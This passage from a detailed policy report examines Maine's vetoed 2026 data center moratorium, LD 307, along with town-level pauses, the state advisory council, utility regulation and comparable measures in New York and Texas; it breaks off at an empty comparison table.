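The official roll call lists 92 as the number of House votes required to override. Common Dreams reported 101, which is two-thirds of all 151 seats, rounded up, but the override rule counts only members who vote.

The second error is Kail's report that the Senate voted 20 to 11 to sustain the veto of LD 307. That vote was on LD 1911, a bill to seal some criminal records automatically, which Mills vetoed the same day. The Senate journal entry reproduced by LegiPlex lists LD 1911 beside the 20–11 count. The Maine Senate's *Advance Journal and Calendar* (2026) for April 29 includes the veto message for that bill, which began in the Senate. LegiScan's history of LD 307 shows no Senate vote after April 14 and records the bill as dead in the House.

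Othot (2026) correctly reported in *Maine Lawmakers Uphold Mills’ Surprise Veto of AI Datacenter Moratorium* that a Senate vote on LD 307 would have been pointless, because both chambers had to override and the House had already failed to. In both chambers, more members favored overriding than opposed it. The 20 senators who wanted to save LD 1911 were one vote short of two-thirds.

### The U.S. Senate race

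Mills was running in the June 9 Democratic primary for the U.S. Senate seat held by Susan Collins, a Republican. Her main opponent, Graham Platner, an oyster farmer and military veteran, supported the moratorium. Mills also favored some kind of pause, but would not accept one that included Jay. After the veto, Platner told NBC News that he was less concerned about the technology than about who controlled it. When new technology is "left in the hands of corporate power", he said, "it is always used to disenfranchise people."

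Critics suspected that donors or business interests had influenced her. Berry called her concern for Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse" and told Common Dreams that "corporate multinationals tend to call the shots" in her administration. He also accused her energy department of working "secretly" with companies on data center plans and failing to disclose this at a public hearing. The article gave no evidence for this accusation.

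Jim Walsh of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that supported the bill, said financial support from people tied to a proposed project raised "serious flags." Federal records show that Buxton, the lawyer for the Sanford project, gave just over $2,000 to Mills's campaign in late 2025. The donation is weak evidence of a motive for the veto because it was small for a Senate campaign and came before Sachs proposed a moratorium in February 2026.

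Mills's own explanation fits her earlier conduct better, because she had promoted redevelopment of the Jay mill in 2024 and asked for an exemption well before the veto. The veto also seems unlikely to have helped her in a Democratic primary, since nearly all Democratic legislators had supported the bill. It might have appealed to some general election voters, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced her.

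When Mills vetoed the bill, Platner led her by more than 25 percentage points in recent polls for the US Senate race, Energy Connects reported. She had stopped running television ads two weeks earlier, on April 10, according to Vermont Public's *Janet Mills drops out of race for US Senate* (2026).

Mills suspended her campaign on the morning of April 30, the day after the override failed. She said she lacked "the financial resources" to continue. Bloomberg Government's *Collins-Platner Maine Senate Race Sharpens After Governor Exits* (2026) attributed her departure to weak fundraising and poor poll numbers. The veto may have lost her some of her remaining support, but she was already behind when she issued it.

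Platner won the June 9 primary, CBS News reported in *Graham Platner projected to win Maine Democratic Senate primary* (2026). He later withdrew after a sexual assault allegation, and Troy Jackson replaced him as the Democratic nominee, according to Viviani's *Troy Jackson defeats Susan Collins in Maine Senate race* (2026). Jackson beat Collins on November 3.

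## Local opposition and town moratoria

Mills vetoed LD 307 partly because Jay's town government wanted its data center. Two other Maine communities had rejected data centers before lawmakers proposed a statewide pause. Many more towns and cities acted after the veto, and by early November at least 29 had adopted a pause or a ban.

### Disputes before the bill

Lewiston's city councilors learned of a $300 million data center plan six days before they were due to vote on it, according to 404 Media's *Maine Is Close to Passing a Moratorium on New Datacenters*. They rejected the project in December 2025. The small coastal town of Wiscasset dropped a $5 billion plan after nondisclosure agreements about it became public.

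Slingshot, an environmental group, campaigned against both projects. One of its activists, Dana Colihan, told the Bangor Daily News that residents had often "discovered these projects in incredibly indirect ways." Officials in Jay also learned of the town's data center from the newspaper. The developers had offered to brief the town manager on the day the story ran. In Ellsworth, a city councilor blamed the backlash on a lack of transparency in planning.

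Developers have ordinary business reasons for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down. But in Maine secrecy seems to have hurt them, because people who found out about projects late had little reason to trust promises about water or electricity.

Many towns that later adopted pauses had no project to hide, so secrecy does not explain all of the opposition. News from other states also contributed. Anne Leslie, a Wiscasset resident, told the town's selectmen in August that she didn't think she had heard of data centers a year earlier, but that there had since been a "tsunami of information" about their effects around the country, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Board gets thanks for eying data center temp ban* (2026).

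### What Maine voters told pollsters

The best evidence of statewide opinion is a poll by the University of Massachusetts Lowell and YouGov, conducted from May 13 to 26, 2026, starting about three weeks after the veto. They asked 650 likely Maine voters how strongly they would favor or oppose "an AI data center being built in your community." UMass Lowell (2026) reported that 72 percent were opposed, including 51 percent strongly opposed. The margin of error was 4.9 percentage points for the whole sample and would be larger for each group below.

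| Group | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 28% | 72% |
| Democrats | 14% | 86% |
| Independents | 23% | 76% |
| Republicans | 45% | 55% |
| Income under $50,000 | 15% | 84% |
| Income $50,000 to $100,000 | 31% | 69% |
| Income over $100,000 | 42% | 58% |

Opposition to data centers among Republican voters helps explain why conservative towns considered pauses even though most Republican legislators had voted against LD 307. People with the lowest incomes were the most opposed, although supporters often argue that poorer communities need the jobs. This may be partly because higher electricity bills would be hardest on them, but the pollsters did not ask people for their reasons.

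Maine voters' opposition seems typical of the country. In the national Quinnipiac poll in March, 73 percent of those who gave an opinion were opposed, almost the same share as in Maine.

The poll gives some support to Sachs's claim that most people in Maine wanted a pause, but the question was about a data center in the respondent's own community and did not mention a moratorium or Jay.

### How a town moratorium works

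Maine towns have had broad power to pass their own ordinances since 1969. A state law, Title 30-A, section 4356, limits how they can use a moratorium on development permits. According to the Maine Legislature's *Moratoria*, the text of that law, a town must show that the moratorium is needed for at least one of two reasons:

- Development that is proposed or expected would overburden public facilities or cause a shortage of them.
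- Existing plans, ordinances and other laws are "inadequate to prevent serious public harm" from development in the area.

A town with no proposal would struggle to use the first reason, because it would have to point to a development it expects. The second reason requires only a gap in the rules. Bangor relied on this second reason in April, according to *Maine Moratoria* (2026), an online list of local pauses.

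*Understanding Moratoriums* (2023), a guide by the Maine law firm Rudman Winchell, advises towns to support their findings with facts and evidence. A moratorium ordinance must also define the use it prohibits, specify how the town will enforce it, and state whether it is retroactive.

A town moratorium can last at most 180 days. The town can extend it for another 180 days if it finds that the original problem still exists and that it is making "reasonable progress" toward solving it. The law does not limit the number of extensions, but a town that keeps renewing a pause without writing rules would have trouble showing progress.

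A city or town council can adopt a moratorium itself. In a town governed by town meeting, voters have to approve it, at a meeting or by ballot. The select board, the small elected body that runs such a town between meetings, can then extend the moratorium without another town vote, after giving notice and holding a hearing.

Filing an application does not by itself protect a developer from a town moratorium, as the Scarborough cannabis case confirmed in March 2026. The application is protected only if the town has begun to review it on its merits. The same rule would have mattered under LD 307. A developer that already holds a final permit and has done substantial construction could claim vested rights.

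A developer could challenge a moratorium by arguing that the town's findings lacked evidence or that the town had renewed the pause without making progress. A takings claim would be even weaker than one against LD 307, because a town's pause is much shorter.

A permanent ban is an ordinary ordinance with no end date, so the town doesn't have to meet the 180-day limit, make the findings required for a moratorium, or show that it is working on new rules. But the town can't defend the ban as a brief pause for study. If the ban is part of the town's zoning, it has to be consistent with the town's comprehensive plan, which sets out its long-term goals for land use. A challenger could argue that the ban conflicts with that plan, or that the town had no rational basis for excluding even a small, quiet data center. A takings claim would still be difficult if the owner could use the land for something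 else.

Maine courts presume that local ordinances are valid, which would help the town, but the legality of banning a whole industry is somewhat uncertain. When voters in Moscow, a town of about 500 people, prohibited commercial solar farms, Central Maine reported that it was unclear whether the ordinance was legal. Moscow had first adopted a moratorium and then a very restrictive ordinance, but some residents wanted no solar farms at all.

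### Sanford and Scarborough

Developers had proposed a data center in Sanford with an expected load of 100 to 300 MW, at the Sanford Woods Industrial and Technical Campus, a site of more than 1,000 acres. In May the City Council adopted an emergency 91-day moratorium so that a task force could review residents' concerns. The moratorium covered data centers with a load of at least 1 MW or at least 10,000 square feet of floor space.

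Mayor Becky Brink said the city had been depending on the state for a broader pause. "I feel like the state let us down," she said, according to the Sun Journal. But the city did not want to drive the project away. Its proposed ordinance stressed that the council meant to support economic development with proper safeguards.

Sanford's moderate statements about its existing rules could have weakened its case in court. The proposed ordinance called them "a generally strong regulatory framework" that was not tailored to data centers, and City Manager Steven Buck said the problem was not an absence of regulation. A developer could have quoted both statements to argue that the rules were not "inadequate", as state law requires them to be for a moratorium. The city could have replied that strong general rules can still fail to control the noise or water use of a 300 MW data center. That reply seems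 reasonable, but Westbrook's draft was less risky because it used the wording of the state law.

Sanford's pause was due to end on August 21, according to Route Fifty's *Local Maine officials look to pause data center development* (2026). LD 307 would have kept the project from getting permits for more than 14 months after that. A 91-day delay is short for a project that would take years to plan and build, so the pause was useful mainly if it led to new rules or better terms from the developer.

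In Scarborough, a developer submitted a plan in April for a data center on a 52-acre lot west of the Maine Turnpike. Town Manager Tom Hall said it surprised local officials, who rejected the application as incomplete. On June 3 the Town Council imposed a 180-day moratorium that halted the plan, according to *Scarborough Town Council imposes data center moratorium* (Cloteaux, 2026). The council chair, Cory Fellows, said the moratorium did not target any specific project. It would give the town time to write requirements on noise and light.

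The draft ordinance applied retroactively from April 1, so it would cover the plan even though the developer had filed it before the vote. The town's legal position was probably strong, because no board had begun to judge the application against its standards and the court had ruled in Scarborough's favor on the same issue less than three months earlier.

A 180-day pause that began on June 3 would end on November 30. Scarborough would have needed to extend it or adopt new rules by then to keep the project on hold into December.

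### Towns with no project in sight

Most Maine towns that discussed pausing data center development in May had no proposal to consider. Tanya Emery of the Maine Municipal Association called their discussions "speculative," but told the Sun Journal that it was better to decide on local priorities "before you get a knock on the door."

Westbrook and Brunswick began early for this reason. Westbrook had defined "data center" in its code in 2019 but had no standards for reviewing data centers. Its draft moratorium applied to new or expanded data centers of any size. Brunswick first considered a threshold of 20 MW or 10,000 square feet, partly to protect a small existing data center that had caused no trouble. In June it adopted a 180-day pause on new or expanded data centers of 1 MW or more, the Portland Press Herald reported.

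The idea then spread to places where a data center was much less likely. In Dixfield, a town of fewer than 2,300 people near Jay, officials scheduled a vote in September because of rumors of a project. *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town in central Maine, considered a six-month ban even though a data center there was unlikely.

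A pause in a town like Dover-Foxcroft has few drawbacks. It delays no actual project, so it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, and it gives the town time to write rules before a developer arrives with lawyers. The main one is that officials could spend months on rules that nobody ever uses.

Some communities decided they did not need a moratorium. Richie (2026) reports in *Maine towns are passing moratoriums on data centers. Why hasn't South Portland?* that South Portland had not adopted one by June 29, although many of its neighbors had. In July the Hampden Town Council decided against a ban. Turman (2026) reports in *Hampden councilors decide against data center ban* that much of the council's discussion was about how the town would approve or deny a data center without one. This was a sensible question to consider, because if a town can already refuse a harmful project under its zoning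 and site review rules, a moratorium adds little protection and may discourage a good project.

North Berwick also skipped a moratorium, but for the opposite reason. Officials thought that putting an ordinance on the November ballot could bring a ban into force sooner than a moratorium would, according to *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium* (Oss, 2026). A moratorium would have given the town time to write a permanent ordinance, which voters would also have had to approve.

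### The November 3 votes

Voters in at least eight Maine towns approved restrictions on data centers on November 3, according to The Maine Monitor. North Berwick's permanent ban passed with 78 percent of the vote. Seven other towns adopted 180-day pauses. Wiscasset's passed with 66 percent, 1,363 to 712, according to the Boothbay Register's *Wiscasset voting* (2026).

Wiscasset voted on a moratorium after the town had already dropped its $5 billion project. In a letter to the Wiscasset Newspaper, *Vote yes for Wiscasset moratorium*, a resident argued that the town still had no ordinance for AI data centers, but allowed that some might someday be "appropriate for small Maine towns." Some voters therefore probably wanted rules more than a lasting ban.

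These results are better evidence of local opinion than the letters about LD 307 that campaigners on both sides collected, because voters cast secret ballots on a specific measure. But the only towns that voted were those where officials or residents already wanted a restriction, so the margins may not represent the whole state.

The next table lists the main local decisions with known terms or results.

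| Place | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bangor | Council approved a pause unanimously, April | To end by August 9 |
| Sanford | Council approved a pause, May | 91 days, from 1 MW or 10,000 square feet |
| Scarborough | Council approved a pause, June 3 | 180 days |
| Brunswick | Council approved a pause, June | 180 days, from 1 MW |
| Hampden | Council decided against a ban, July | None |
| Eastport | City approved a pause by mid-August | Put a proposed underwater data center on hold |
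| Bucksport | Town approved a pause, October | Could end in under six months if the town updates its rules |
| Wiscasset | Voters approved a pause, 66% to 34%, November 3 | 180 days |
| North Berwick | Voters approved a ban with 78%, November 3 | Permanent |

Before the November votes, The Maine Monitor had counted at least 21 municipalities with similar ordinances. The eight new ones bring the total to at least 29, or about 6 percent of Maine's nearly 500 cities, towns and plantations. Fewer may still have been in force in early December, because the earliest moratoria, including those in Bangor and Sanford, would have expired by then unless the councils extended them.

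### Town pauses compared with LD 307

Richard Ellis, a Brunswick councilor who called the veto a "travesty", described the town pauses as "kind of a stopgap" until the Legislature could act, according to Route Fifty. The pauses are in some ways stricter than LD 307 would have been. Sanford and Brunswick set their thresholds at 1 MW, so neither would permit a 19 MW data center during the pause, though the state bill would have allowed one.

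The short terms of town moratoria are a serious weakness. A 180-day pause that began on November 3 would end on May 2, 2027. The Legislature could still be in session then, and an ordinary law passed at the end of the session would not take effect until about September. To bridge that gap, each town would have to extend its pause once, which it can do only if it has made enough progress to justify an extension. The extended pause would last until October 29, three days before LD 307's end date.

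A town moratorium also leaves state agencies free to process applications. The state takes longer to process a wastewater discharge license than a single moratorium lasts, so a developer could apply for the license during the moratorium and lose little time, if it was willing to risk money on a project the town might later reject. LD 307 would have stopped both state and local reviews.

Much of Maine has no moratorium, so a developer can avoid one by choosing a different town. In the large areas with no local government, residents have no town meeting or council that could adopt a moratorium. Uneven rules could push data centers toward the places least able to review them, though a big project also needs a strong power connection, which limits where it can go.

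Small towns may also struggle to make good use of the time a moratorium gives them. They can easily copy the moratorium itself from another town. Westbrook and Brunswick used much of the same language, and Dixfield's lawyers supplied a text that matched Brunswick's. But writing limits on low-frequency noise or peak water use takes technical knowledge that many towns lack. The state council's final report could help if it includes standards that towns can copy.

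No town can protect its residents from higher regional electricity prices, and LD 307 could have done so only partly. Local voters are best placed to judge noise, traffic and the use of town water, but they have less reason to consider costs or savings for people elsewhere. A town could accept a data center that raises other people's supply charges, or reject one that would have helped all of a utility's customers pay for underused power lines.

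Town moratoria have the local consent that Mills thought LD 307 lacked. They let Sanford, Hampden and Jay reach different decisions, and a town that wants a data center can still pursue one. The governor's argument for local control applies equally to towns that want to refuse data centers, and the November votes suggest that many do.

Some officials worry about the economic cost of this opposition. In February, when Sachs proposed the state moratorium, Senator Matt Harrington objected that it "would harm" a data center development in his York County district, according to Route Fifty. Supporters say data centers can create jobs, reduce local taxes and bring growth. The drafts in Westbrook and Scarborough listed possible harms but mentioned none of these benefits, so supporters could fairly complain that the towns had considered only one side. A town that rejects a large project may give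 up millions of dollars a year in property tax.

The pauses may also discourage investment outside the towns that adopt them. The developer of the Jay project had no dispute with the town government, but said that public opposition to data centers had made potential customers nervous. A company comparing Maine with other states may worry less about one town's 180-day pause than about the chance that the next town will adopt one too. Clear, predictable rules could reduce that worry, so towns that want a data center also have a reason to write them.

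## The state advisory council, the utility inquiry and the next Legislature

Many of the towns that paused data centers in 2026 lacked the technical staff to write permanent rules. Governor Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on April 29, the day the override failed, to recommend statewide protections. The PUC also opened an inquiry into how Maine's utilities handle large data centers. Neither the council nor the PUC had finished its work when a new Legislature took office on December 2. By then, a senator had submitted another moratorium proposal.

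### What the executive order did

In *Executive Order 5*, Mills asked the council to study large data centers and recommend policies, including new laws. The goals were to protect ratepayers, keep the grid reliable, limit environmental damage, and allow "responsible and appropriately sited economic development". The order also told the state's energy department to start work with the PUC "as soon as possible" on protecting ratepayers, without waiting for the council's report.

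The order did not pause approvals. Its preamble states that Maine should reduce the risks of data centers "without precluding or delaying responsible ongoing local efforts". This matched the governor's reason for the veto.

In its account of the first meeting, States Newsroom described the new body as the council that LD 307 had proposed. The two were similar, but they differed in several ways:

| | Coordination Council in LD 307 | Advisory Council |
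|---|---|---|
| Created by | State law | Executive order |
| Led by | The energy commissioner | The energy and environmental commissioners |
| Members | 14 | 17 |
| Business seats | None | At least two |
| University seats | None | One |
| Meetings | At least five | No minimum, but ten scheduled |
| Public comment on the draft | Required | Not required, but allowed |
| Final report due | February 1, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |
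| Data centers of 20 MW or more in the meantime | Approvals paused | Approvals allowed |

Governor Janet Mills' office announced a 15-person council in *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. The order lists 15 kinds of members, but one entry covers both Central Maine Power and Versant Power and another calls for at least two businesses, which probably explains why the total became 17.

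Seven members are state officials. The others represent towns, tribal nations, three electric utilities, an environmental group, a labor union, the University of Maine and two private organizations. The order allowed a data center developer to take one of the private seats. The co-chairs instead chose the chief information officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute, and a vice president of Penobscot General Contractors, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. The council therefore had no member whose main business was running data centers.

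Some council members had already taken sides. Jack Shapiro of the Natural Resources Council of Maine had suggested a moratorium at LD 307's public hearing. Nick Paquet leads a local of the electrical workers' union, whose members could get work building data centers. This is not necessarily a problem, since the council is meant to weigh competing interests.

The order exempted the council from Maine's public records and open meetings law, although it asked members to work openly where practical. The council held public meetings and posted recordings and summaries. But the exemption means residents have no right under that law to demand, for example, a member's emails with a developer. The exemption was an odd choice when secrecy had already caused so much distrust of data center projects.

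The council dissolves 30 days after it submits its report, or by February 28, 2027, if it meets the deadline. Unless Governor-elect Hannah Pingree extends it, lawmakers writing bills based on its advice could no longer consult it after that.

### How the council worked

Under its work plan, the council would spend June through August studying existing safeguards, risks and practices elsewhere, then discuss policies and draft recommendations from September to December.

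After an introductory meeting on June 3, the council spent one meeting each on the environment, energy and economic development. It held two online listening sessions, on August 27 and September 1, and took written comments from August 25 to September 2. Members discussed policy options on September 9 and possible recommendations on October 7. They scheduled two more meetings, for November 12 and December 10.

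The council also ran public surveys on each topic. Stacie Smith of the Consensus Building Institute, who led the discussions, presented early results from the energy survey in July, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's *July 9 DCAC Meeting Summary* (2026). The survey was open for another week. Slides from the June meeting included a caution that the public comments they summarized were "not a scientific survey".

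### What the public said

Budion reported that most speakers at the listening sessions were worried about data centers. Like the surveys, the sessions drew people who already cared about the issue, so they are more useful as a source of specific proposals than as a measure of public opinion.

Jackie Elliott supported a moratorium and thought the AI industry was a bubble that would burst. She wanted firm agreements in advance so that the public would not pay for the damage. Maura McDermott compared the risk to Maine's PFAS contamination, which others had caused and the state had to deal with. Exit fees can protect utility customers if a data center closes, but they do not cover the cost of emptying cooling systems or clearing an abandoned building. A separate cleanup bond could cover that work.

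Karen Raye, the Eastport city councilor, said the city was spending money on lawyers, hearings and a review of its ordinances before federal regulators had accepted the application for an underwater data center in Passamaquoddy Bay. A town cannot recover this money through property taxes if the project is never built. The state could require developers to pay for an independent reviewer chosen by the town, which would also help with the shortage of experts that Raye and Senator Stacy Brenner described.

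The main disagreement was over who should decide. Brett Brockway of Maine Vision 2040, which favors AI development, wanted the state to set limits to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment, and then "let the towns decide." He said some communities had spent 40 years wondering where growth had gone. Amy Davidoff had said at the earlier session that a data center "isn't a one-town deal" and that neighboring communities should have a say.

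These positions are closer than they seem, because Brockway accepted statewide rules for effects that cross town lines. Electricity costs are the clearest example. Noise, traffic and water use are harder cases when they affect the next town but not the whole state. Maine could give neighboring towns a formal role in the review without giving each a veto.

Kat Taylor feared that developers would target the unorganized territories, the parts of Maine with no local government, though Taylor did not oppose data centers in general. A rule that relied on town consent would offer little protection to people in those territories, so the state would need a separate process for them.

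Remick French, a retired technology executive and another founder of Maine Vision 2040, asked the state to identify suitable sites before developers proposed them. French favored places with strong infrastructure, local support and old industrial buildings. Such a list would give developers more certainty and direct them to underused power lines. It could also raise expectations in the listed towns, so the state would need to make clear that listing a site did not mean approving it.

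### The PUC's inquiry

On May 20, the energy department asked the PUC to open a proceeding on how Maine handles large data centers, according to the Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3* (2026). The department wanted to know what financial protections utilities already require. In response, the PUC opened an informal investigation (docket 2026-00142).

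An informal investigation can show where the rules are weak, but it does not change anyone's rates. To change rates, the PUC would need to approve new utility terms or decide a formal case. As of early December, the PUC does not appear to have announced any conclusions.

The executive order set three aims for protecting ratepayers. The PUC already has some power over each, but none is entirely within its control:

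| Aim | What could go wrong | What the PUC can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid higher supply costs | Demand raises the wholesale price, or customers pay for power plants built for data centers that never open | Question demand forecasts before approving long-term power contracts | It does not set the wholesale price |
| Avoid higher grid costs | A data center closes before it has paid for the equipment built to serve it | Require minimum charges, exit fees and collateral | Federal regulators oversee transmission |
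| Make data centers pay the costs they cause | A utility spreads the cost of upgrades among all its customers | Approve a special tariff or a contract for one site | Some regional costs are hard to trace to one customer |

If Maine signed 20-year contracts for new generation to supply several expected data centers and only one opened, customers could be left paying for power they did not need. Requiring data centers to pay for their own generation would protect customers better than having the state buy it.

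The inquiry is worthwhile because the PUC can set many of the terms on which a utility serves a data center, but it cannot provide all the protection the executive order called for.

Two environmental groups, Acadia Center and the Natural Resources Council of Maine, filed joint comments by June 26. *Acadia Center Submits Comments Regarding Data Centers in Maine* (Berman and Poplavska, 2026) lists their themes as clean energy, innovation by utilities, community engagement and a focus on Maine. The focus on Maine is important because rules written for Virginia, where the grid is crowded, may not suit a state with spare power lines at old mills.

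### The draft report

The council released its draft in the first week of December, with recommendations on the environment, energy and the economy. Budion reported that the draft called for thorough protections against the effects of data centers. The recommendations have no legal force, although Shepherd described them as proposed rules. To put them into effect, the Legislature would have to pass a law or an agency would have to adopt rules under its existing powers.

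The draft would also remove several incentives that developers often seek. The main ones still available after LD 713 are local tax agreements, economic development grants and possibly the state's older equipment tax refund program. Michael Duguay, whose economic development department had to study these incentives under LD 713, sits on the council.

Restricting local tax agreements would be more complicated than ending a state grant. Tax increment financing (TIF) also protects a host town's school aid, so a complete ban on TIFs for data centers would hurt some towns as well as developers. Lawmakers could avoid much of the harm to towns by banning only the payments to developers.

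Ending incentives would protect taxpayers, but a developer could give up every tax break and still raise the cost of electricity for everyone else.

Radio host Matt Gagnon questioned whether data centers should face different rules from other industries, according to WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026). His point is reasonable for electricity, because a factory that draws 80 MW could require the same new lines as a data center with the same load. A rule based on load would therefore be fairer than one based on the type of business. A noise limit would likewise be fairer if it applied to all industries.

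The case for treating data centers separately is stronger for tax incentives, since data centers provide few permanent jobs for the money invested. Some technical rules may also need to apply only to data centers, such as limits on sudden swings in power use at sites that train AI models.

The public could comment on the draft until 5 p.m. on December 11, but the council's last scheduled meeting was a one-hour session on the morning of December 10. Members would need to add a meeting or find another way to consider comments that arrived after that session before the final report was due on January 29.

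### Two bills for 2027

Senator Nicole Grohoski and Sophie Warren, a representative who had just won a Senate seat, announced their plans on November 12, before the draft came out. Grohoski had resubmitted LD 307's moratorium with the same end date, November 1, 2027, Butts reported. Because the Advisory Council already existed, she left out the part of LD 307 that would have created one.

Warren submitted a separate bill to put the council's main recommendations into law. She wanted it to protect ratepayers, water and land, and to make data centers provide good jobs and benefits to their communities. The details would depend on the council's unfinished report. Neither bill appears to have had a public number by early December.

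The case for a moratorium has changed since April. LD 307 would have stopped large projects while the state studied them, but the council will finish its study by the end of January. The new pause would cover the months between the report and the date when new laws take effect. Opponents can fairly argue that this is a weaker reason to stop an industry. Supporters can reply that the risk is now more definite, because the owner of the Jay mill has applied for permits and could get them under the current rules.

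Democrats won larger majorities in November, and Pingree has said she would sign a ban, according to The Maine Monitor. The article calls the towns' 180-day pauses "temporary bans", so her promise probably covers a moratorium like LD 307 and does not necessarily mean she wants a permanent ban.

### Why the emergency clause matters

Supporters will need two-thirds of each chamber to pass the bill with its emergency preamble, which would start the pause immediately. If Pingree then signs it, they will not need another two-thirds vote to override a veto.

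That means 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate. LD 307 never received more than 83 and 21, so the same level of support would leave the new bill 18 votes short in the House and three short in the Senate. Absences would make the threshold harder to reach, because the number needed stays the same however many members vote.

An ordinary bill needs only a majority, but the 90-day wait after adjournment would leave very little time for a pause that ends on November 1:

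| How the bill passes | When the pause would start | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| As an emergency, signed on March 1 | March 1, 2027 | 8 months |
| As an emergency, signed in mid-June | Mid-June 2027 | About 4½ months |
| As an ordinary law, with adjournment in mid-June | Mid-September 2027 | About 7 weeks |

Without the emergency clause, the bill would have almost no effect unless lawmakers also moved the end date. They could extend it into 2028 and pass the bill by a simple majority, but developers would still have until September to obtain permits, or less time if the Legislature adjourned earlier.

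Grohoski was confident of "united, bipartisan support". That confidence has some basis, since 11 of the 13 members of the previous energy committee backed some version of a pause. An exemption process might win more votes, but the House rejected one by a wide margin in April, and some supporters of a strict pause might abandon a bill that allowed the Jay project.

Pingree's comment that Jay should not be a "testing ground" makes such an exemption less likely. But the Department of Environmental Protection has to judge a permit application by the standards in state law, not by a governor's opinion.

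A new moratorium might also come too late to stop the Jay project. LD 307 did not make clear whether it covered applications already under review. If Grohoski's bill uses the same wording, the mill's owner could argue that the pause does not apply to the applications it filed on November 9. Lawmakers could prevent that dispute by stating whether the pause covers pending applications.

Warren's bill could put agencies on the same tight schedule as LD 307 would have. If it passed as an ordinary law in June, they would have only about seven weeks to write detailed standards before a pause ended on November 1.

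## Other states, Congress and the industry after Maine's vote

By early December 2026, no state appears to have enacted a statewide data center pause, but two governors had imposed pauses on their own authority. New York Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, stopped state environmental permits for large data centers on July 14. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, halted new grid connections on August 3 and environmental permits on September 21.

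New York's Legislature also passed a moratorium bill on June 4, 51 days after Maine's final vote. The bill was still on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

### New York's bill and executive order

New York's bill passed 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Overriding a veto in New York takes two-thirds of all elected members, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members, so supporters could override one if nobody changed sides. LD 307 never had two-thirds support in either chamber of Maine's Legislature.

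New York's bill would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more for one year. Hochul chose to issue an order instead of signing it. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reports that her staff said an order was faster and that the bill raised more complicated questions that needed negotiation. The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, said at the time that she was "really supportive" of this approach.

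New York's executive order works through the state's environmental review process, as DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains. One agency must study the effects of data centers in general, including their energy and water use, air pollution and noise. Until that agency submits the final study, the environmental department must set aside data center applications that were incomplete on July 14 if the project is at least 50 MW. The pause therefore has no fixed end date, though ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that it would last up to a year.

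Unlike LD 307, New York's order lets towns issue their own permits, so a developer can get local approval during the pause and then wait for the state. The order also covers centers that "can consume" 50 MW, even if they use less, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). That wording avoids much of the dispute over what "load" meant in LD 307.

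In Maine, a 50 MW threshold would have covered the Sanford proposal and, at its 82 MW figure, the Jay project, but not the 26 MW Loring project or the 24 MW center that Lewiston rejected. New York faces far more development. Its grid operator had requests for nearly 12,000 MW of new data center load in May. Even at the highest estimate for Sanford, the Jay, Loring and Sanford proposals total about 400 MW, roughly 3 percent of that amount.

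Hochul had once taken a position close to Mills's position on Jay. According to UA Get Involved's *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, a repost of a New York Times article, she had said that localities should decide, and some people worried that she would veto the Legislature's moratorium. Both governors ordered a study, but only Hochul combined it with a pause. Mills's order avoided delaying local projects, so it did not test whether a Maine governor could pause permits without the Legislature.

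The campaign for New York's bill continued after the order. Gonzalez spoke at a rally on December 2, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted Hochul to sign the bill. It has a lower threshold than the order and would add permanent rules on renewable energy, labor standards and payments to host communities. Developers would have to hold a public hearing in the host community and disclose a project's expected energy use, water use and public incentives. Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the session's remaining bills (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). In September she had announced new transparency and incident reporting requirements (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*).

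### The Texas pause

Abbott changed his position more sharply than Hochul did. In November 2025 he said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development." In June 2026 he told state regulators to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. On August 3 he ordered the state's grid operator to audit every data center that wanted to connect (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

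The audits collect information from developers on power and water use, effects on nearby communities, ownership and tax breaks. On September 21 Abbott told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data centers until the audits were complete, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

This approach might have resolved Sachs's complaint that lawmakers never got proof that the Jay project would use little water and energy. In Texas, developers must answer such questions before the state will approve their projects.

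Texas's August order pausing data center approvals could delay about 300 large data centers but did not cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support* that industry leaders supported the audit, while policy experts questioned how much it would slow the industry. Established developers may benefit if the audit removes speculative projects from the line for grid connections.

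Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who will have to decide whether to keep the pause.

### The other moratorium bills

Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the North Dakota Legislature's July memo, *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). The memo names only 14 of the states. The fifteenth is probably Michigan, which appeared in an earlier count by the research group Good Jobs First.

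The proposals' thresholds ranged from 1 MW in Virginia to 50 MW in South Dakota, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The next table compares Maine's bill with the New York and Texas measures and four other proposals. Details for those four come partly from webhosting.today's *11 US states want to ban data centers* (2026) and NationofChange's *States introduce temporary moratoriums, strict conditional restrictions pausing new construction* (2026), which are less authoritative than the legislative memo.

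| State and measure | Threshold | Length | Main exemptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
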